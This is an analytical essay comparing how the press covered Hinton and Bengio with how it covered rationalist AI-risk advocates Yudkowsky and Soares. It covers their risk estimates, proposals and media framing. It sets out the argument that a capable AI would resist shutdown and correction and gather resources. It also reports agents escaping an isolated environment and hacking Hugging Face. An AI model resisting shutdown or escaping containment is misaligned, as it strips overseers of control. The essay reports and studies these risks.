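# Scientists and prophets: press coverage of Hinton and Bengio compared with coverage of rationalist AI-risk advocates, 2023–2026

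## Who the warners were and how they came to public notice

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People argued about it for about two decades, mostly online and in a few small institutes, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the argument reached the general press. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, computer scientists whose research made the new systems possible, became two of the best-known people warning of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, were also among the best known. They belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. Reporters have often presented Hinton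 and Bengio as eminent scientists sounding an alarm and Yudkowsky as the prophet of a doomsday sect, although there are exceptions on both sides.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio both owe their reputations to neural networks, the technique on which nearly all current AI rests. A conventional program follows steps written by a programmer, whereas a neural network learns from examples. It consists of layers of simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, which influence one another through connections of varying strength called weights. To teach a network to recognise cats, engineers feed it many labelled pictures, compare its answers with the labels, and adjust the weights slightly to bring the next answers closer. After enough rounds, the weights hold the patterns that distinguish cats, although nobody has ever stated those patterns and researchers find it hard to extract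 them. "Deep" learning uses networks with many layers.

Hinton was born in London in 1947 and came to artificial intelligence from psychology. According to his biography at the University of Toronto, he took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1978, and taught at Carnegie Mellon before he moved to Toronto. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that a network trained with backpropagation could form its own internal representation of its data. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights accordingly, and most neural networks still learn this way. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a prominent competition in recognising objects in photographs. Google bought their company the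 following year, for $44 million according to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), and Hinton worked there half-time for the next decade.

Bengio studied electrical engineering and computer science at McGill University. In a 2000 paper, he introduced a way of representing a word's meaning as a long list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. His group later devised a form of attention, which lets a translation system give more weight to the words in a sentence that matter most for the word it is producing. Today's chatbots depend on both ideas. He also founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, which by 2019 had 300 researchers and was the world's largest academic centre for deep learning.

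That description of Mila comes from the Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. ACM (2019) gave the 2018 award, with its $1 million prize, jointly to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. In the early 2000s the three belonged to a small group that still believed in neural networks, and ACM recalled that their attempts to revive interest in the field first met with scepticism. In the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, Hinton took the prize as a sign that the profession had accepted "that this stuff isn't crazy". So Hinton and Bengio had themselves spent years holding an opinion that others thought eccentric. Their opinion won acceptance because it produced machines that worked and results that anybody could check, whereas a forecast of human extinction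 cannot be tested in a comparable way.

Five years later, Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, a subject in which he holds no degree. He shared it with John Hopfield of Princeton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) explains how their work drew on physics. Hopfield used the physics of magnetic materials to build a network that stores images as states of low energy. Given a damaged picture, the network adjusts the values of its units step by step to lower its energy until it reaches the most similar stored image. Hinton built on this network to create the Boltzmann machine, which uses statistical physics to learn the characteristic features of a kind of data from examples. It can then classify images or generate new ones of the same type. The Academy, like ACM before it, honoured inventions and did not rule on whether AI might one day kill everyone.

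### Yudkowsky, Soares and the rationalists

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979. He left school before finishing middle school because of ill health, never attended high school or college, and taught himself. In 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took the name MIRI in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, the opposite of its purpose today. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. He was therefore warning about AI some twenty years before ChatGPT. Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take another 20 to 50 years, and that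 he had since cut his estimate to 20 or less.

From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts on human reasoning, probability, morality and AI, at first on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a community site for discussing the same subjects. Its readers came to call themselves rationalists. The name refers to their ambition to notice and correct for their own mental biases, and has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes. The community became centred in the San Francisco Bay Area, though its membership is loosely defined and many people read the blogs without joining anything.

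Although Yudkowsky has no degrees, Oxford University Press and Cambridge University Press have both published chapters by him, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his proposals in their standard textbook on AI. His colleague Soares followed a more ordinary path. He graduated in computer science and economics from George Washington University in 2011, worked at Microsoft and Google, and left Google for MIRI in 2014, nine years before Hinton's widely reported departure from the same company. He became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and its president in 2023, when Malo Bourgon took over as chief executive.

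The rationalists overlap with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and effort, and who have paid for much of the work on AI safety. Soares invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, within days of taking charge of MIRI. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to the movement, as of July 2022. It had also received almost $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. These ties make it easy for a reporter to mistake rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety researchers for a single group.

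A "doomer" is a person who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. Opponents generally use the label as an insult, though some of the people it describes have adopted it. Doomers and others in the technology industry often state a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity.

### From the pause letter to the autumn of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter in which more than 1,000 technologists and researchers asked AI laboratories to stop training the largest models for six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. Hinton did not, nor did Yudkowsky, who thought it asked for too little. On 29 March, in the TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and argued that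 governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing a "rogue datacenter". A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

Yudkowsky's TIME article divided people who might have been expected to support it. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one participant described showing the article to four friends outside the movement. One deferred to the experts and favoured a drastic slowdown, while another shared the worry but found the piece overwrought. The participant granted that four friends could not represent TIME's readership. Other contributors were harsher. One expected people working on alignment to lose credibility, and another called the plan "absolutely insane" for anybody who, like the commenter, put the chance of doom below 20 per cent. The argument over whether Yudkowsky's manner would damage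 the cause thus began within days, among the cause's own supporters.

On 1 May, Hinton, who was 75, told the New York Times that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. Prakash reported his worries about fake images and text, about jobs, and about companies enlarging their systems before they knew whether they could control them. Hinton took care to say that Google had behaved responsibly.

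Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun had not signed, so the three Turing laureates were split, and newspaper readers could not rely on the award alone to decide whom to believe. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the text to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign it. He also wanted to correct the impression, common even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers".

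His organisation, the Center for AI Safety, first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it spread from them to the laboratories. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put "Top AI Scientists Warn" at the top, named Hinton and Bengio first, and grouped the notable signatories by credential: Turing Award winners, writers of standard textbooks, and the two most cited computer scientists. The list includes nobody from MIRI. Rationalists did not object to this approach. A LessWrong post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, carried the announcement and expressed the hope that the statement would move extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public treats as respectable. Journalists who wrote about eminent scientists that day were following the campaigners' own presentation.

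MIRI's leaders had grown pessimistic about their research by 2020, and after ChatGPT's release they shifted much of their effort to persuading the public and politicians. The main result was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares published with Little, Brown in September 2025. It was on the New York Times bestseller list by early October, almost a year after Hinton won the Nobel Prize.

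In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of an environment the company had believed was isolated and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, declaring that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly". Later that month, OpenAI held back its newest model over safety concerns. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal describes how commentators who had stayed out of the subject now rushed into it all at once.

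They also argued about the warners themselves. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) carried a New York Times opinion piece by a Georgetown University computer scientist, whom Singal identifies as Cal Newport. Newport argued that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic speak of catastrophe because they have absorbed rationalist ideas, not necessarily because they have alarming evidence. The ties he listed are substantial; Yudkowsky, for instance, introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major investor. But the theory does not easily explain Hinton, whom the column does not mention and who changed his mind after seeing what the large systems of 2022 could do. Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes, replied that many people in AI safety are indeed odd, but that this does not justify dismissing their claims.

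### Frames

Newport and Singal were fighting over what journalism scholars call framing, the choice of what to make prominent in a story, which suggests to readers how they should judge its subject. Framing need not involve any false statements. Business Insider introduced Yudkowsky in 2023 as an AI researcher who had warned about the technology since the early 2000s. Newport introduced him as a precocious teenager who fell in with techno-utopians and thought he could save the world. Both descriptions have a basis in his life. Reporters could likewise introduce Hinton as the Nobel laureate who gave up his post to speak out, or as a man who sold his company to Google, worked there for ten years and spoke up as he left.

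Reporting on the warners ranged from deferential coverage, in which the reporter establishes the speaker's standing and relays the warning with little challenge to its grounds, to sect framing, which uses the vocabulary of cults, prophets, faith and apocalypse. Some warners often received the first treatment and others the second. If Hinton and Yudkowsky were making the same claim, the difference must come from who they were, their employers and associates, or the habits of newsrooms. If Yudkowsky was claiming much more, and with more certainty, then some of the difference was justified.

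## How far the two groups were saying the same thing

Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares all think that machines smarter than people could escape human control and kill everyone, and they give much the same reasons. They disagree about how likely this is and about what governments should do, although the gap over policy has narrowed since 2025.

### The argument they share

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI could drive humanity extinct. People could misuse it, for example to design a deadly virus, or the AI could pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Writers on the subject worry more about the second and reason about it step by step.

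The argument begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, then found he could not eat. Engineers who give an AI a goal may make the same kind of mistake, and a capable system would pursue the goal they gave it instead of the one they intended.

Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. A system told to cure a disease cannot do so if somebody switches it off, and it would work faster with more computers and money. This holds even if nobody asked the system to do these things and it does not value its existence for its own sake. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate, or "instrumental", ones.

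Suppose such a system becomes more intelligent than the people who run it. This could happen quickly if it can improve its own design, since each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Its operators notice that its goal is wrong and try to change the goal or shut the system down. The system has a reason to resist, because it cannot reach its present goal if they succeed. By then it plans and persuades better than they do, so it stops them.

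Critics can reject any of these steps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own and thought that people could always switch off one that misbehaved. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected drives for self-preservation to emerge spontaneously. All four warners see advanced AI as an agent.

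The argument is much older than ChatGPT, and several people developed it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. Yudkowsky had turned to the problem by 2003. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote in 2008 about the drives AI systems would tend to develop, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the instrumental convergence thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2019 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and textbook writer, used the story of Midas to illustrate the problem. Yudkowsky was early, but university scholars had been making the case for years before Hinton and Bengio took it up.

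Hinton's wording is sometimes close to Yudkowsky's. In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a hostile AI as "an entire alien civilization". Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that "we're creating alien beings" (Constantin, 2026). Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would have to get things right on "the first really critical try", because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Hinton told the Guardian that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

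They also imagine similar disasters. In NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), Hinton tells the BBC that an AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design biological viruses or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Yudkowsky's article described an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build artificial life.

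Bengio's account is broader. In DW's 2023 article *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, he worried that engineers might specify a goal badly, that an AI might adopt harmful subgoals on the way to a harmless one, and that something like natural selection might eventually favour selfish systems. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* also covers people who deliberately tell an AI to do something catastrophic. His "subgoals" are what Omohundro and Bostrom call instrumental goals.

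Bengio says in TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* that he and Hinton reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Two experts changing their minds separately is better evidence than one following the other. But Bengio was talking only about Hinton, and he did not claim that either of them had worked out the argument without help from earlier writers.

Many of their colleagues did not know those writers' work. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unworried because they have not met the argument, or may not have looked for it because they were unworried. Only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, so the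 percentages are rough. Even so, a reporter who asked an ordinary AI researcher about Yudkowsky's central idea could easily have concluded that it was peculiar to his circle.

### How sure they are

Hinton usually puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Root.cz's *Geoffrey Hinton říká, že s pravděpodobností 10-20 % lidstvo vymře*, he had long put it at 10 per cent over 30 years, then raised the figure in a BBC radio interview in 2024. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 per cent within a single decade was not an unreasonable estimate, although "nobody knows how to estimate it". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked the 10 to 20 per cent figure as unscientific, but Hinton does not claim to have calculated it.

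At a press event in Vienna in 2026, Hinton placed himself between deniers who put the risk at zero and prophets of doom who put it at 99 per cent, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. He said "reasonable people" like himself think the risk is significant, and added that his figure also meant we would probably be fine if we did the right things.

Bengio's number is less clear. *P(Doom)*, a page on a prediction market (a site where people bet on future events), took it to be 20 per cent. It also quotes him as putting the chance of holding off large-scale attacks at "maybe 50 per cent", and as saying that even a 0.1 per cent chance of doom would make him spend the rest of his life trying to prevent it. The exact figure evidently matters little to him.

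Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of catastrophe. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, which Vox published when their book was new, gives Yudkowsky's figure as 99.5 per cent and Soares's as "above 95 percent". Soares objected to the word "risk", because nobody in a car heading for a cliff talks about "gravity risk". TIME's 2023 profile of Yudkowsky gave his estimate as 99 per cent and reported that in April 2022 he had put humanity's chance of survival at zero. A spokesperson told the magazine that MIRI does not match its employees' pension contributions because AI will be so disruptive, "for worse or for better", that ordinary retirement planning is pointless. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist outside MIRI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, according to Field.

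Some of the gap comes from people answering different questions. Hinton is estimating the chance that AI kills everyone within some period, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly talking about what happens if somebody builds one, as in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that somebody would build one, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone, would answer 25 per cent to Hinton's question and 50 per cent to theirs.

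Most of the gap is real, though, and Bengio's FAQ helps to locate it. He asks readers to assign their own probabilities to four statements, on the assumption that society and its laws do not change much:

- A: somebody builds AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
- B: given A, somebody deliberately instructs it to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, somebody instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
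- D: if B or C happens, existing defences protect us.

The overall risk is the probability of A, times the probability that B or C follows, times the probability that the defences fail. A reader who says 80 per cent for A, 50 per cent for B or C, and 50 per cent for D (the defences hold) gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. To get above 95 per cent, the reader must be almost sure at every stage, for example 99 per cent for A, 99 per cent for B or C, and 2 per cent for D.

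Yudkowsky is that sure. He argues in TIME that nobody currently knows how to make an AI care about people, so he considers statement C nearly certain once the machine is powerful enough. He compares humanity's attempt to defend itself to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. In Bengio's scheme, catastrophe happens only if several things go wrong, but Yudkowsky thinks survival requires, among other things, careful preparation and scientific discoveries that nobody has yet made. Hinton and Yudkowsky can accept the same argument and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about whether researchers can learn to control such machines in time.

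The two groups differed less on when this might happen. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio each expected AI to outperform humans at every task within 5 to 20 years. Hinton put superintelligence only ten years away, according to the headline of Krone's *KI-Pionier*, from 2026. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that extinction could come within a decade. Yudkowsky gave no date in TIME. He thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more.

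Yudkowsky and Soares also use other people's estimates to support their case. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended leading AI conferences, 48 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Comments from prominent scientists, including Hinton, follow. This is good evidence that the danger deserves attention, but it supports an estimate like Hinton's much better than one like theirs.

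### What they asked governments to do

In TIME, Yudkowsky demanded a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computer clusters, track every GPU (the kind of chip used to train AI) and set a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, the governments inside it should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

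Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, gave the most alarming reading of Yudkowsky's text. He explained on Twitter that he meant governments should be prepared to bomb a data centre even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons, not that they should launch a nuclear first strike. But the headline had some basis, because he had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. TIME's later profile made his position sound milder than it was by describing air strikes as a response to violations of an agreement, when he had also wanted them for countries that never signed one.

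Some effective altruists thought the proposal less strange than it sounded. In the forum thread about Yudkowsky's article, one commenter argued that treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention ultimately rest on a threat of force, and that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions first. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But as somebody replied, Israel had nuclear weapons and its targets did not, so these cases tell us little about what would follow an attack on China.

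Hinton and Bengio began with much milder requests. In 2023 Bengio recommended more research on safety and policy. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, the two joined 22 other experts in asking companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio went further in 2024 on *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs Are Playing Dice*, saying that countries should criminalize building machines that are superior to us and not attached to what we want, as they have with human cloning. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to develop "non-agentic" AI, meaning systems that do not pursue goals by themselves.

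In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. CyberScoop reported that it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed.

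Hinton repeated the demand to The Times in September 2026. Dnes.bg's *Кръстникът на ИИ отново предупреждава* quotes him as calling it very foolish to develop superintelligence without scientific agreement that it could be done safely. His remarks accompanied a bill, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, to ban developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom and commit the government to seeking an international ban. Russell also wanted legislation, and compared the companies' conduct to Russian roulette.

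A ban on superintelligence would still leave companies free to train many of the systems Yudkowsky wanted to stop in 2023. The demand for "broad scientific consensus" also implies that the ban might one day end. The sentence Hinton and Bengio signed leaves out what governments should do about a country that ignores the ban. Anybody who wants an effective worldwide ban must eventually answer that question, and Yudkowsky's public answer damaged his reputation.

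The joint letters show the same pattern of agreement about the danger and disagreement about remedies. Bengio signed the pause letter, but Yudkowsky declined to, although he called a six-month pause better than none. Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which proposed no remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares are not among the prominent signatories the center displays, but they may still have signed, since hundreds of people did. Constantin reported that in October 2026 Hinton and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who called for a global organisation to set rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to record each failure to contain them.

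| | Probability | Timing | Route to disaster | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% within 30 years (2024, Root.cz); 10% within a decade "not unreasonable" (2026, NDTV Profit) | AI better than people at every task in 5–20 years (2023, TIME); superintelligence in ten (2026, Krone) | AI smarter than people takes over, using persuasion, viruses or cyberattacks (2026, NDTV Profit) | A regulator like those that approve medicines, and a network of safety institutes (2026, News.at); no superintelligence for now (2026, Dnes.bg) |
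| Bengio | 20% (2023, as *P(Doom)* has it) | 5–20 years (2023, TIME); extinction possible within a decade (2025, The Next Web) | Badly specified goals, harmful subgoals, selfish AI (2023, DW) | Safety research and better policy (2023, DW); a ban on superintelligence (2025, CyberScoop) |
| Yudkowsky | 99% (2023, TIME); 99.5% (2025, Vox's article) | No date; a laboratory may cross the line without noticing (2023, Yudkowsky) | An indifferent superintelligence escapes from its computers and builds its own life forms (2023, Yudkowsky) | An indefinite worldwide halt, with air strikes if necessary (2023, Yudkowsky) |
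| Soares | Above 95% (2025, Vox's article) | Whenever anybody builds superintelligence (2025, Vox's article) | Companies "grow" systems that nobody understands or can steer (2025, Vox's article) | Stop all efforts to build it, by bombing data centres if necessary (2025, Vox's article) |

### What 10 per cent and 99 per cent imply

A simple calculation shows when the difference in probability matters. Suppose that a worldwide halt backed by air strikes would halve the chance that AI destroys humanity but add 10 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. If we count the war as being as bad as extinction and ignore the benefits of AI that people would give up, the halt does more good than harm only if the chance of extinction without it is above 20 per cent, because half of that chance must be more than 10 points.

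The halt removes 49.5 points of risk at 99 per cent but only 5 at 10 per cent, and it adds 10 in both cases, so it reduces the total risk only in the first. The forum commenter who called the plan insane at anything below 20 per cent had reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, and granted that it made sense for a person as sure as Yudkowsky. However, the result depends heavily on the guess about war. If air strikes added only 2 points to the risk of nuclear war, the halt would be worthwhile at any *p* above 4 per cent, and Hinton's figure would justify it too.

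Now take a less burdensome measure, such as compulsory safety testing, and suppose that it cuts *p* by a tenth and has drawbacks equivalent to half a point of extinction risk. It removes 1 point from Hinton's 10 per cent and 9.9 points from Yudkowsky's 99 per cent. The benefit exceeds the drawbacks in both cases, so both men should support it. But it leaves Hinton with a risk of 9 per cent and Yudkowsky with a risk of about 89 per cent. To Yudkowsky it hardly matters, which is why he could call the six-month pause an improvement and still refuse to sign the letter proposing it.

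Hinton told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This comparison is a good argument for precautions when people lose little by refusing a risk, as with a bus. It does not by itself support measures that are seriously dangerous themselves, and Hinton has not used it that way.

### Whether the differences justified harsher coverage

Yudkowsky gave journalists good reasons to treat him more severely than Hinton. A claim of 99 per cent needs more evidence than a claim of 10 per cent, and Hinton admits that his estimate is rough. Yudkowsky should also expect hostile questions when he asks governments to accept some risk of nuclear war. Even a participant in the effective altruist discussion argued that people who know their estimate is far from most experts' should hesitate to act drastically on it, but granted that advising governments is much less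 objectionable than acting alone, because governments will also hear from other experts.

These are reasons to challenge what Yudkowsky says, and reporters could do so without discussing his community. Vice's writer objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the war his proposals might cause. The Vox writer found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", but found compelling arguments on the other side too. The writer concluded that each camp was defending an entire worldview, though the headline applied that criticism only to the doomers.

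Near-certainty may explain some of the religious language. In the Vienna report, Hinton himself speaks of prophets of doom (*Untergangspropheten* in the reporter's German), defined only by their figure of 99 per cent. But the word "cult" describes how a group recruits members, treats them and responds to their doubts, and neither a probability nor a proposal to bomb data centres is evidence about any of that.

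## How stories about Hinton and Bengio were written

Reporters described Hinton's career because he had no community around him for them to describe. Many took their descriptions from Cade Metz's article *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, published in the New York Times on 1 May 2023.

### The New York Times story

Metz presented Hinton as an inventor. Hinton took up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and made them his life's work. The network he built with two students in 2012 led to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and one of those students, Sutskever, became chief scientist at OpenAI. Readers could gather that Hinton had already been right once about an idea most experts dismissed.

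Hinton then explained why he was worried. He said "a few people" had believed that AI could become smarter than humans, but he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more. (Yudkowsky was one of the few.) He told people to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and project the difference forwards. He was not hopeful about regulation, because countries and companies can work on AI in secret, which they cannot do with nuclear weapons. He wanted leading scientists to work together on controlling the technology.

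According to Metz, a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. Hinton said he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. The comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist in charge of building the first atomic bombs, began with Hinton himself. When people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he used to borrow Oppenheimer's answer that a scientist who comes across something "technically sweet" goes ahead with it. Metz added that Hinton no longer says this.

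Hinton objected to the story on the day it appeared. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced his Twitter post, in which he complained that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". Metz had given almost the same reason, that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks. But Metz had also written that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit, which is probably what he objected to. Readers expect someone who resigns in order to criticise his employer to have something to reveal about it, whereas Hinton had nothing to reveal about Google and was praising it.

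### How other outlets retold it

The Associated Press and Fortune asked Hinton for comment and got no immediate reply, so they had to rely on what he had told the New York Times, the BBC, CBS and MIT Technology Review. Reporters working from someone else's interview cannot ask follow-up questions, which accounts for some of the deference in these stories. Prakash, writing for Fortune, quoted Hinton, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Google's head Sundar Pichai, but nobody who disputed Hinton's warning.

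Descriptions of Hinton's regret also became stronger as the story spread. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* kept Metz's qualification and said Hinton "partly" regretted his advance. Prakash's headline and opening paragraph said he regretted his life's work, without qualification.

Retellings also differed on what Hinton feared. Prakash's Fortune headline attributed his regret to "bad actors", and most of the fears in her article concerned fake images and lost jobs, although she also quoted his doubts about control. Neowin reported that he thought AI might one day get rid of humanity. People who read only the Fortune article would have seen a famous scientist worried mainly about misuse, which is much less contentious than worrying about extinction. Some of the respectful coverage of Hinton in 2023 was therefore about a milder claim than the one that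 made Yudkowsky notorious.

The fullest challenge came in the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023). The reporters began by calling alarm about AI a "popular pastime" and named Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger among those who had taken it up. They then wrote that concerns from "insiders in the AI research community" were attracting more attention. This placed Hinton above the other alarmists before the article had quoted him.

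But five of the story's 18 paragraphs present the view that the harm AI already does matters more than "hypothetical scenarios" about superhuman machines. The reporters quoted Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until that February, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit. West said that AI systems were making existing inequality worse and asked whose needs the discussion of risk put first. Nelson had given her interview the month before, so she was not responding to Hinton. Both women objected to the priorities, and neither disputed that machines might escape control, so someone could agree with them and still think Hinton was entirely right about the future.

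LeCun disputed the danger itself, but the reporters gave him half a sentence. They wrote that both of Hinton's fellow laureates had "expressed concerns about the future of AI", then added that LeCun had taken "a more optimistic approach".

Hinton's resignation served as evidence that he meant what he said, an argument he made himself. He told MIT Technology Review that he could not discuss safety without thinking of Google's business while Google was paying him, and that even his praise of the company would be "much more credible" after he left. Leaving removed an obvious reason to hold back, though it could not show that his forecast was correct. It was also less dramatic than "quit" suggests, since the Associated Press reported that Google described the 75-year-old as having retired, and Smithsonian Magazine noted that the job was part-time. The departure still became a standard part of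 his biography. More than two years later, Fortune was still telling readers that he had sold his company to Google, left ten years later to speak out, and feared what bad actors would do.

### The nickname

Fortune's *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) dated the "godfathers" nickname to 2019, when Hinton, Bengio and LeCun received the Turing Award. A version of the nickname is older. Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews with AI researchers, described Hinton as "sometimes known as the Godfather of Deep Learning". PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers* still used that version in May 2023 and supported it with a quotation from the Royal Society, which had elected Hinton a fellow in 1998.

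The older form is more accurate. Researchers had founded AI as a field by the time Hinton was nine, and for decades most of them thought neural networks were a dead end. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, which the Nobel Prize's organisers recorded in December 2024, he recalled that people in AI "basically refused to allow people to publish" such work. That makes him an odd choice for godfather of the whole field. He also said that he and Terry Sejnowski, whom few newspaper readers have heard of, had worked equally on the Boltzmann machine, and that Sejnowski "could easily have been the third person" named for the Nobel Prize.

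Journalists rarely disputed the nickname "godfather of AI", though some distanced themselves from it. The Associated Press qualified it with "so-called", and the Hungarian news site 444 introduced Hinton in 2026 as a researcher whom the British press likes to call the godfather of AI. Hinton's own university, the University of Toronto, used the nickname in the title of *The Godfather in Conversation*. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still led with it in June 2026, although Hinton had by then won a Nobel Prize.

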